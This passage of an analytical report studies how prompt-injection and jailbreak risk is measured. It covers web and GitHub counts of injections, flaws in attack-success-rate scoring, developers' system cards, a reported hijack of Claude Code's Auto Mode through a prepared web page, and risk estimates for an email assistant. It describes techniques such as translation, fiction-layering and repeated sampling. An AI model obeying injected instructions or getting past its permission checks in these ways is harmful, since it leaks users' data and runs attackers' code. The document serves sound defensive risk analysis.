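Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses on the open web for phrases typical of injections and confirmed 12,075 cases, about ten per million. Nakibly and Babo quote a rate of 13 per million, but that figure includes cases from two specialized search engines whose pages are not part of the 1.2 billion. Few of the confirmed cases resemble the attacks in contests. In about 80% of cases the site's own operator had placed the text, often to keep AI systems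 from copying content or to detect automated visitors.

Repetition is as common here as in contests. Including the cases from the two search engines, the study has 15,387 injections, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times.

Old or copied attacks also tend to be weak. Khodayari and colleagues tested injections from the web on 13 models. The models followed them at most 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and about 1% of the time or less when the page kept its structure. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks on five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When they removed the hidden comments before the model read the text, none succeeded. Both teams used existing attacks, and an attacker who cared about a particular target would presumably write a better one.

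### Why the denominator is rarely known

Confirmed breaches are harder to find than planted attacks. Researchers have extracted credentials from commercial coding agents in demonstrations, but these don't show how often criminals do the same. If an attack on GitHub did steal an access token, the clearest trace would be on the attacker's own server. Even then, the theft might not be a crime in the usual sense, because six of the 43 attacks sent their data to services that security researchers often use for tests. Nakibly and Babo did observe an agent obeying a hidden request when it proposed a change to a live project called Fleet, but the request was harmless and only asked AI agents to identify themselves.

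Automated counts of attacks can be very inaccurate when real ones are this rare. The researchers' classifier labeled 1,019 of the GitHub texts as attacks, but when they checked by hand, only 32 were. The classifier had put the other 11 genuine attacks in a different category. A provider that published its own classifier's total without checking it by hand could overstate the number of attacks more than twentyfold and still miss a quarter of the real ones.

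The GitHub census could count all 95 million new reports and proposed changes from June to September 2026 because they are public. Only the provider could make such a count for emails, private documents and chatbot conversations. The provider would still have to find the attacks its detectors missed, which likely include the successful ones.

The hostile share in the breach formula is the share of hostile items among those an agent reads, which neither census could measure. Even an exact count of published items would not give a deployer this figure, because an injection on a web page does nothing until an agent reads it, and one page may have no such readers while another has a million. A company can estimate the share for its own agents by having people check a random sample of the content those agents have read, including content that no detector flagged. If the true share is one in 3.3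 million, however, a sample of 10,000 items will almost certainly contain no attacks, and the company will learn only that the share is probably below one in 3,300.

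## What audits of published scores found

A company that can't count the attacks on its own agents has to rely on scores that developers and researchers publish. Two groups of researchers examined how testers produce these scores, and both found that a score can depend more on the judge and the number of attempts than on the model or the attack.

### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Huang's team concluded that their own attack was more effective because it succeeded on 89% of goals, while an established attack called GCG succeeded on 31%.

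GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model less likely to refuse a request. Huang and colleagues ran it for 500 steps per goal, then sampled one answer. Their own attack left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. It sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring program passed the most promising one to the judge. The 89% for their attack is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the 31% for GCG is an ASR@1.

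Even a very weak attack can score well with 392 attempts per goal. If each attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success on every goal, the attack would succeed on 89% of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from different steps of its search.

They also checked whether the settings themselves made the models less safe. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and sampled 49 answers to each request under every setting. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

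An invented example shows how ASR@49 can rise while the average success rate stays the same. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. At a higher temperature, 16 always succeed, 80 succeed 5% of the time and four never do. The average success rate is 20% at both temperatures, but ASR@49 rises from 20% to about 90%. Similarly, in the experiment, a higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none before, and 49 attempts were enough to exploit it.

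### Asking the same question 50 times

Chouldechova and colleagues next examined Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues gave each method about 50 attempts per goal but tried each unaltered request, the baseline, only once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline success rate was 31% and the best method's was 88%.

When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 attempts as well, 83% of the requests succeeded. Most of the 17 methods had scored below 60% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But repetition alone may account for most of the best method's lead over the baseline.

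The 83% was measured at a temperature of 2.0, which is far above normal settings and may make a model produce a lot of nonsense. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, used the same Llama model at 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models, for its experiment with 100 answers per unaltered request. A strict judge found a harmful answer for half of the requests, and the most lenient judge found one for every request. One of the researchers read through the answers without formal criteria and put the share at about 42%. Repetition therefore works at ordinary settings too, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

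### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. One, conceptual coherence, requires the two scores to estimate quantities that would be worth comparing even if testers could measure them perfectly. Comparing an ASR@392 with an ASR@1 fails this condition however large the sample, much as a drug trial would if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

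To meet the condition, testers have to state which goals they sample from, what counts as success, and what the attacker may do, including the number of attempts allowed. Comparisons between types of harm often do not meet this condition. If a model resists 99% of attacks in one category and 95% in another, the requests in the second category may be easier to achieve, because test builders rarely match difficulty across categories.

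The other condition, measurement validity, requires each score to accurately estimate the quantity it stands for. A score can fail this condition if the test requests are unsuitable. Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model has no reason to refuse. In their political activities category, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be acceptable.

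An inaccurate judge can violate it too. Suppose a share a of a model's answers is truly harmful, and the judge flags a share t of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones. Then

expected score = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Two equally safe models can therefore get different scores if the judge makes different mistakes on each. In the paper's example, half of each model's answers are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The first model scores 46% and the second 60%. These scores result if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second.

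Some judges make more mistakes on one model than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook one type of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for harmful help, but rarely made this error with other models. Changing the judge also reversed the ranking of two models in that study. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. In the 2023 comparison, Huang and colleagues had to filter out answers that their judge marked harmful but that contained only a technical marker.

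Readers can rarely correct an unfair comparison, because they would need a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

### 96% or 2.7%, depending on the judge

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much a score can change when only the judge changes. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each, and scored the answers with three judges. The first judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a Qwen3 language model that rated whether an answer refused and how specific and convincing it was.

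The table averages the results over the three models. The translation attack translates each request into four languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and then translates the answers back into English.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Request hidden in layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
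| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to two judges and the worst according to the third. The team read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 of them only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

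The judges disagree in both directions, so no fixed correction would convert one judge's scores into another's. The classifier counted no successes for the fiction attack, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56 out of 150. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting. Qwen3 also wrote the rewordings for the persuasion attack, which may have inflated that attack's score.

Giving two attacks the same limit on attempts also reversed their ranking. On Vicuna, the fiction attack succeeded on 32% of goals with one answer per goal, while an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five answers per goal, the fiction attack's success rate rose to 66%, and that of the rewording attack, limited to a single search, fell to 16%.

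The rewording attack lost starting points as well as answers, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Each version was also run only once. Even so, a developer who trusted the original ranking would have put the rewording attack first, although a user with five attempts would do much better with the fiction attack.

### How retries multiply a judge's mistakes

A judge that is accurate on single answers can still make a test with many attempts unreliable, because its false alarms accumulate just as real successes do. Suppose every answer a model gives is safe, and the judge wrongly flags each one with an independent probability of 0.5%. Attacks would then appear to succeed on about 39% of goals within 100 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives a similar example, in which a 1% false-alarm rate produces false successes on about 39.5% of goals within 50 attempts.

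| Judge's false-positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

To keep false successes below 1% of goals in a test with 100 attempts per goal, a judge can mislabel no more than about one safe answer in 10,000. A tester can't confirm an error rate that low with a few hundred labeled examples.

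The errors also make real improvements look smaller. Suppose attacks truly succeed on 20% of goals within 100 attempts, and a new defense stops them all. With a 0.5% false-positive rate, the measured ASR@100 falls only from about 52% to 39%.

Missed breaches matter less as the number of attempts grows. If each attempt at a goal has a 10% chance of success and the judge misses half of the successes, the measured chance of a breach within 100 attempts is still 99.4%.

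In practice, a judge tends to repeat the same mistake on similar answers, so false successes affect fewer goals than the formula predicts. But an attacker who uses the judge's scores to choose the next attempt may learn to produce answers that fool it, and false successes could then affect more goals than predicted.

People need to check only the answers that the judge flags. In a test with 100 goals and 100 attempts at each, a 0.5% error rate produces about 50 false flags among 10,000 answers, and a person can read 50 answers in an afternoon. If the test stops at the first flag for each goal, the tester should resume the attack whenever the reviewer rejects that flag, because a false alarm could otherwise end the attack before a real breach.

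### When "at k" means the opposite

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if all k trials succeed, while most studies require only one success. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of ten in a row. A reader who saw only "ASR at 10" could not tell which rule applied.

Monteuuis and colleagues also use k to mean two different things. When they build a set of attacks, k is the number of times a prompt has to work on the model, but when they evaluate the finished set, it is the number of times the judge has to call the result harmful.

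Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For the PAIR attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero to remove its randomness, the rate did not fall. The drop therefore came entirely from randomness in the judge's verdicts, not from less reliable attacks. The test set had only ten requests, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

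Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that attack success rates based on a single verdict are too high. Whether they are depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. If a judge labels a truly harmful answer as harmful 95% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, it will give that label ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts would then remove many false successes but also miss 40% of real ones, far more than a majority vote would miss.

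A score based on withstanding "all" attempts can still be equivalent to the usual measure, ASR@n. In its jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all n attempts. In the remaining cases, at least one attempt succeeds, so ASR@n is 100% minus the reported score. If the model withstands all ten attempts on 80% of goals, ASR@10 is 20%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in older jailbreak papers, which define "Top-1" in two different ways. Some papers count a goal as a success if any of the attack's templates works on it, while others report only the success rate of the single best template. If three templates each work on a different third of the goals, the attack scores 100% by the first definition and 33% by the second.

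Choosing the best template after seeing the results biases its score upward. If 50 templates each have a true success rate of 20%, the highest score among them will be about 33% in a test with 50 goals.

### How developers report robustness

System cards are harder to compare than research papers because each developer chooses its own tests. The table covers tests from OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's July and September cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. For Google, it uses the research paper by Kurakin and colleagues instead of a model card. Developers have since published newer cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, so the table shows how developers report results and does not rank current models.

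| Developer and test | Attacks and attempts | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known jailbreaks | Fixed set of prompts | Share of attacks refused |
| OpenAI, long conversations | Adaptive, with a varying number of attempts | How often the model withstands every attempt |
| OpenAI, indirect injections | Automated | Average share of queries withstood |
| Anthropic, known injections | Fixed set, with 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
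| Anthropic, coding agents | Automated, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | Share of attempts and share of scenarios |
| Anthropic, browser agents | Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios (Opus 5) | Share of scenarios, with safeguards off and on |
| Google, simulated agent tasks | Adaptive, with up to 320 queries on each of 100 tasks | Share of tasks on which attackers succeed |

Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed test come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to produce training data, so a high score is less likely to mean that Astra merely memorized the attacks. The attackers in the long conversations were also new to Astra.

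For indirect injections, OpenAI reports that average defense accuracy per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This gain of less than four percentage points cut the share of successful attack queries to about an eighteenth of its former level. At the new rate, 50 independent queries would still have about a 10% chance of at least one success.

The developers also differ on whether they test with safeguards. OpenAI's jailbreak tests leave them out, while Anthropic's browser tests report results with and without them. Reporting both is more useful because some companies build on the bare model, which lacks the safeguards, and others buy the finished product, which includes them.

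Developers report statistical uncertainty inconsistently. OpenAI prints 95% confidence intervals beside its scores on known jailbreaks. When a developer gives the number of scenarios, readers can calculate a rough interval. Attackers succeeded in 11 of Anthropic's 40 coding scenarios, which gives an interval of about 16% to 43%, and on 13 of Google's 100 tasks within 150 queries, which gives about 8% to 21%. These intervals account only for chance in which scenarios the testers chose, not for a better attacker. Gray Swan's improved attacker succeeded in all 40 coding scenarios.

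OpenAI's 99.79% and the 99.61% of attempts that Opus 5 stopped in the coding test are both shares of attempts, but the attackers and tasks were different, so the 0.18-point gap doesn't show which model is safer. Scores can be hard to compare even within one company. OpenAI warns against direct comparison with scores in its earlier cards because its policies, graders and test sets change. It has also retired two older injection tests that recent models nearly always passed. Retiring them was sensible, but it ends the record of progress on those tests.

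### Zero in 720, then ten in 15

In August 2026, two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave results that seem to contradict each other. In Claude Code's Auto Mode, a classifier decides whether the agent may carry out an action, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, announced that Auto Mode would become the default for most individual users and small teams.

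Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the system with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in Auto Mode, or against two other Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* success rates of 60% to 80% on a small sample. He asked the agent to summarize a web page he had prepared, and the agent ended up running his code on the user's computer. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tested three variants of the attack five times each. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the variants worked three, three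 and four times.

That makes ten successes in 15 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 38% to 88%, which is wide but well above zero. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

Both results can be correct because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs averaged over 72 scenarios, whereas Rehberger built one attack for this target and measured how reliably it worked. His 67% corresponds to s in the earlier model of reuse, the success rate of an attack that someone has already found. It does not measure how often a fresh attempt succeeds. If his attack had been a 73rd scenario in the commissioned test, the overall success rate would have been about 0.9%.

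The commissioned attacks were also a weak test of Opus 5. Trajectory Labs had tuned them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and the contests showed that attacks that beat a weaker model often fail on a stronger one. None of the attacks succeeded, but by the bounds given earlier, that result is still compatible with a success rate of 0.4% per attempt, or with 4% of similar scenarios always leading to a breach.

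The test provides even less evidence about Auto Mode. With the permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. If Auto Mode had added no protection, a second run of 2,160 attempts would still have produced no successes about 13% of the time. The models were already stopping nearly all of these attacks, so the test could not measure what the classifier added.

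The same announcement also includes weaker results. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British safety company, had inserted into real coding sessions. In another study, it let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not apply to real traffic. It also says that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

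Rehberger reported his attack to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative". According to his paraphrase, which is the only source for the company's reply, Anthropic said that the system was working as designed and that Auto Mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee. The Next Web reports that Anthropic did not answer The Register's request for comment. Rehberger advises running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it.

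The attack does not refute Anthropic's main argument for the change, which was that users are worse than the classifier at blocking dangerous commands. In the study of dangerous commands, 1,053 paid testers blocked only 13.6%. Rehberger did not test whether a person approving each step would have stopped his attack. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make Auto Mode the default in most of its Claude apps for the same groups of customers. A company whose users had been approving commands out of habit may still be safer with Auto Mode, but it would have made a serious mistake if it stopped isolating its agents because of the 0.00% result.

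### Practices that mislead deployers

Some common practices make a system look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous, so a deployer can't correct for them by always adjusting scores in the same direction.

- Comparing scores with different numbers of attempts favors the attack that had more, as with Huang and colleagues' 392 answers against one. A defense that faced only single attempts looks too safe for the same reason.
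- Giving the unaltered request only one attempt exaggerates what a jailbreak method adds. A deployer who blocks the method will then underestimate the remaining risk, since plain repetition reached 83% on Llama 2 7B.
- Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a breach overstates risk, by about 93 percentage points for the translation attack if the Qwen3 judge was right. A poorly matched classifier can understate it, and one gave the fiction attack a score of zero.
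- Including requests that a model may properly answer overstates risk, as with the request for tips on dating apps.
- Leaving a judge's flags unchecked overstates ASR@N by more and more as N grows. It also understates the benefit of a good defense.
- Reading an all-of-k score as an any-of-k score understates the chance of a breach. An attack that works half the time would appear to succeed 0.1% of the time in ten attempts, when the chance of at least one success is 99.9%.
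- Quoting only an average per query understates the share of goals that a persistent attacker will achieve. OpenAI's 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra needs a companion figure for repeated attempts, and its card supplies one from a different test.
- Applying a score to a product with different safeguards can mislead in either direction. OpenAI's jailbreak scores overstate the risk in its own protected products, while Anthropic's browser results with safeguards on understate the risk for a company that runs the model without them.
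- Treating a clean result against attacks tuned on another model as a success rate of zero understates the risk from a targeted attacker, as the Auto Mode test did for anyone who relied on it alone.
- Treating the success rate of one finished attack as typical overstates how many attempts will succeed. Rehberger's ten successes in 15 runs don't mean that two thirds of all injections get past Auto Mode.

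## Estimating the risk of one deployed system

To estimate risk, a deployer has to multiply the attack success rate by the number of attacks and the harm from a breach. Security analysts were doing this for ordinary computer systems long before language models, and most published methods for AI extend the same calculation.

### Frequency, vulnerability and loss

The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) sets out a standard version. Its first input is threat event frequency, which is how often someone acts in a way that could cause a loss. The second is susceptibility, the chance that such an event does cause one. (CIS's *FAIR*, a guide from the Center for Internet Security, calls this vulnerability.) The third is the size of the loss. Primary loss, such as the cost of an investigation, follows directly from the event, while secondary loss, such as fines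 or lost customers, follows only some events. So

expected annual loss = events per year × susceptibility × (primary loss + chance of secondary loss × secondary loss)

The standard recommends accounting for uncertainty in every input, for example by using ranges, and allows results such as "a 50% chance of losing more than $100,000 in the next year".

Susceptibility is the hardest part of FAIR to apply to a language model. FAIR derives it by ranking attackers by capability and estimating what share of them a control would stop, which assumes that attackers capable enough to beat the control always succeed and the rest always fail. But a language model may refuse the same email nine times and follow its instructions the tenth. An analyst can enter a measured success rate instead, but then has to decide whether an "event" is one email or a whole campaign. For a campaign of ten emails, the right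 rate is ASR@10, and using ASR@1 could understate the risk almost tenfold.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same product to AI misuse. For each route to harm, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by their chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. It then multiplies the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for a public interface and may be higher for open weights. Using one factor for all harms is a strong simplification, because removing a model's safeguards may greatly increase one kind of harm and barely affect another.

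Insurers need to estimate a system's risk to set prices. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose multiplying the severity of a failure, its probability and the customer's usage. They would estimate severity from past incidents and hostile testing, probability from simulations of normal use, and usage from the provider's records. These sources substitute for a claims history, which insurers don't yet have. However, simulations of normal use can't show how often criminals will attack. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) has the same gap. It takes costs from records of cyber incidents but doesn't treat those records as direct evidence of how often AI agents will cause claims.

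Insurers also worry about many customers claiming at once. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one provider's model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers. They consider this the most uncertain part of the price.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When nobody has counted the attacks, modelers can ask specialists to estimate them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. They studied attackers who use AI, not attacks on AI systems, but the structure is the same:

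annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers split the chance of success into the steps an attack requires, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and multiplied the chances of completing each step given the one before. They used threat reports and past cases to set a baseline without AI. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine security experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. For the other eight kinds of attack, a language model made the estimates while playing five different experts. A simulation drew repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of annual damage.

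The weakest step is inferring how criminals will behave from a benchmark score. Neither of the study's two benchmarks measures skill at deceiving people, which many attacks depend on. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

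Other researchers ask experts about the outcome directly. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed a particular AI capability was widely available. Asking directly avoids multiplying several guesses together, but makes it harder to see why two experts disagree.

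### From red-team hours to expected harm

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its simulated universal jailbreak, uses safeguard tests most directly. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. This one concerns amateurs who attempt large-scale harm.

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain the answers. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent, with time added for account bans. The developer combines and extrapolates these curves.

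Experts supply the other inputs: how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success rises with time spent, both without AI and with an unprotected assistant. Suppose an attacker with an unprotected assistant would reach a certain chance of success after time t. If the red team needed time E to get the same requests answered, the model assumes that safeguards delay that chance until time t + E. Then

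annual harm = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

where the average depends on how long attackers persist. The developer subtracts the harm expected with no assistant and compares the difference with the limit.

An invented example shows how the delay reduces risk. Suppose 20 people a year start a project that takes ten weeks with an unprotected assistant and then has a 10% chance of success. If half of them persist for ten weeks, one succeeds per year on average. If getting past the safeguards adds 20 weeks and only 5% of people persist for all 30 weeks, the average falls by 90%, to 0.1 a year, even though the safeguards make no request impossible to fulfill. If 0.04 a year would succeed with no assistant, the protected assistant accounts for the other 0.06.

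This result depends heavily on how long attackers persist, which experts have to guess because would-be attackers don't answer surveys. If 25% of attackers would continue for 30 weeks, the average would be 0.5 successes a year, five times as many. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They respond by choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

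They also say that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. A single email can make an assistant leak a file, so the simpler FAIR calculation suits an email assistant better.

### Choosing a rate for an email assistant

In this example, a company's 1,000 employees use an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the mailbox and can send messages. An outsider wants it to send him confidential information. Each hostile email is an attempt, a campaign is a series of these emails aimed at obtaining one piece of information, and a breach is a leak of confidential information.

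*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published test, a contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Participants had to write an email that made the assistant send a message without its user's permission. In the hardest version, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 attempts in the main phase succeeded.

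That rate is a poor estimate for the company's attackers. It pools different models, tasks and defenses, and it includes the many drafts teams wrote while learning. Participants knew which defenses they faced and received feedback on every attempt, whereas an outsider who emails a company usually gets none.

A smaller experiment in the same paper fits better. The researchers had a language model compile the techniques behind successful attacks and use them to write 500 new emails, without revising any that failed. The emails made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 send the forbidden message 2% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini 18% of the time. This resembles an attack by someone who knows the published tricks but can't see the assistant's responses. GPT-5.2's rate, based on ten successes in 500 attempts, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. Newer models may do better. For a low value,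 the email challenge described earlier had no successes in more than 6,000 emails, which suggests a rate below 0.05%.

The 2% is an average, and some information will be easier to extract than the rest. If every goal had a 2% chance per email, a campaign of ten emails would succeed 18% of the time. With the very unequal Beta population used earlier (α = 0.1, with β adjusted to keep the average at 2%), it would succeed 11.1% of the time.

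This figure can be checked against the contest results. In the hardest version, 16.6% of teams eventually succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with all the defenses combined, and 60% did when a text classifier was the only defense. These rates would apply to an attacker who can practice on a copy of the assistant. Teams that beat the text classifier needed an average of 89 attempts before their first success, and those that beat a language model acting as a guard needed 506.

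### The other inputs

The number of hostile emails is much less certain. If each employee receives 20 outside emails on each of 250 working days, the company receives 5 million a year. About two of those would be hostile at the average rate of attacks found on GitHub, and about 2,000 at the rate for gemini-cli, the heavily targeted project. The middle estimate of 60 and the division into campaigns are both invented.

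There is little evidence from real email. When Microsoft (2026) searched email for invisible characters that can hide injections, it found finance-themed phishing messages that used the characters to get past filters. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections their email security company sees are meant to trick AI security tools into passing a message as safe. A company that counted every injection as an attack on its assistant would therefore overestimate the threat.

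The estimate must also include universal attacks, which criminals can reuse until someone fixes the flaw. IT Brief New Zealand quotes a researcher at the security company Proofpoint as saying most reports of prompt injection still come from research and speculation. But Proofpoint has also found tools for sale to criminals that generate emails containing injections. The middle case assumes that one universal attack appears every two years and that ten copies reach the deployed system before the fix. It also assumes that half of the copies work, close to the 55% measured for reused attacks in the prompt-injection game. How often such attacks appear probably depends on the model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models.

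Permissions can stop a leak even after the assistant has obeyed an injection. In the middle case, the assistant can send messages only to approved addresses, which we assume stops 90% of leaks. In the high case, the only protection is asking the user for approval. Anthropic's paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, so in this case 86.4% of leaks get through. Account bans don't prevent any leaks here because the attacker doesn't need an account with the assistant.

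Each leak costs $5,000 to investigate (an invented figure), and some leaks become full data breaches. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach in 2025 at $4.4 million worldwide and over $10.2 million in the United States. If 1% of leaks become full breaches at the worldwide average, the expected loss per leak is $49,000.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
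|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year × emails in each | 2 × 1 | 6 × 10 | 100 × 20 | Low and high totals from GitHub rates, the rest invented |
| Average success rate per email | 0.05% | 2% | 18% | Published tests |
| Universal attacks a year × copies received | 0.1 × 2 | 0.5 × 10 | 2 × 40 | Invented |
| Share of leaks that permissions let through | 1% | 10% | 86.4% | High from a published test, the rest invented |
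| Share of leaks that become full data breaches | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | Invented |
| Expected loss per leak | $13,800 | $49,000 | $515,000 | Chubb's averages (the American one for the high case) and an invented $5,000 |

### From $14 to $35 million a year

The middle case works out as follows:

leaks from ordinary campaigns = 6 × 11.1% = 0.666

leaks from universal attacks = 0.5 × 10 × 50% = 2.5

leaks after permissions = (0.666 + 2.5) × 10% = 0.317

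expected annual loss = 0.317 × $49,000 ≈ $15,500

The low case gives about $14 a year and the high case about $35 million. The high case has 68 leaks a year, but a company that noticed them would switch the assistant off long before there were that many. Setting every input to its extreme at once also exaggerates the range, since the true values are unlikely to all be at the same end.

The middle figure of 0.317 is the expected number of leaks in a year, not a 32% chance of a leak. If a universal attack either gets around the permission rule completely or fails completely, its leaks come about five at a time, and the chance of at least one leak in a year is only about 11%.

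Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which uncertainties matter most.

| Input changed | Annual loss at its low value | Annual loss at its high value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | $1,600 | $134,000 | 86 |
| Universal attacks | $3,800 | $199,000 | 53 |
| Loss per leak | $4,400 | $163,000 | 37 |
| Campaigns and their length | $12,400 | $88,900 | 7 |
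| Success rate per email | $12,400 | $22,400 | 1.8 |

Permissions affect the estimate most, and the company controls them more directly than any other input. Replacing the user's approval with a list of approved addresses cuts the estimate from $134,000 to $15,500 without changing the model.

The success rate per email affects the estimate least, even though its high value is 360 times its low value, because universal attacks cause most of the leaks in the middle case. Under the model's assumptions, half of the copies of these attacks work however well the assistant resists ordinary emails. Without universal attacks, the same change in the success rate would change the estimate about 70-fold. How much a better defense score would reduce this company's risk therefore depends on how often criminals will find and reuse universal attacks, which nobody has measured for email assistants.

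### Is 99% a failing grade?

A company that has estimated its risk still has to decide how much to accept. Willison (2025) rejects the argument, which he often hears, that a defense against prompt injection that works 99% of the time is worthwhile because no security fix is perfect. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a website runs as a command in its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing the text to the database separately from the command. If they make a mistake, correcting it restores full protection. If the fix worked only 99% of the time, he argues, nothing that relied on such databases would be safe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security.

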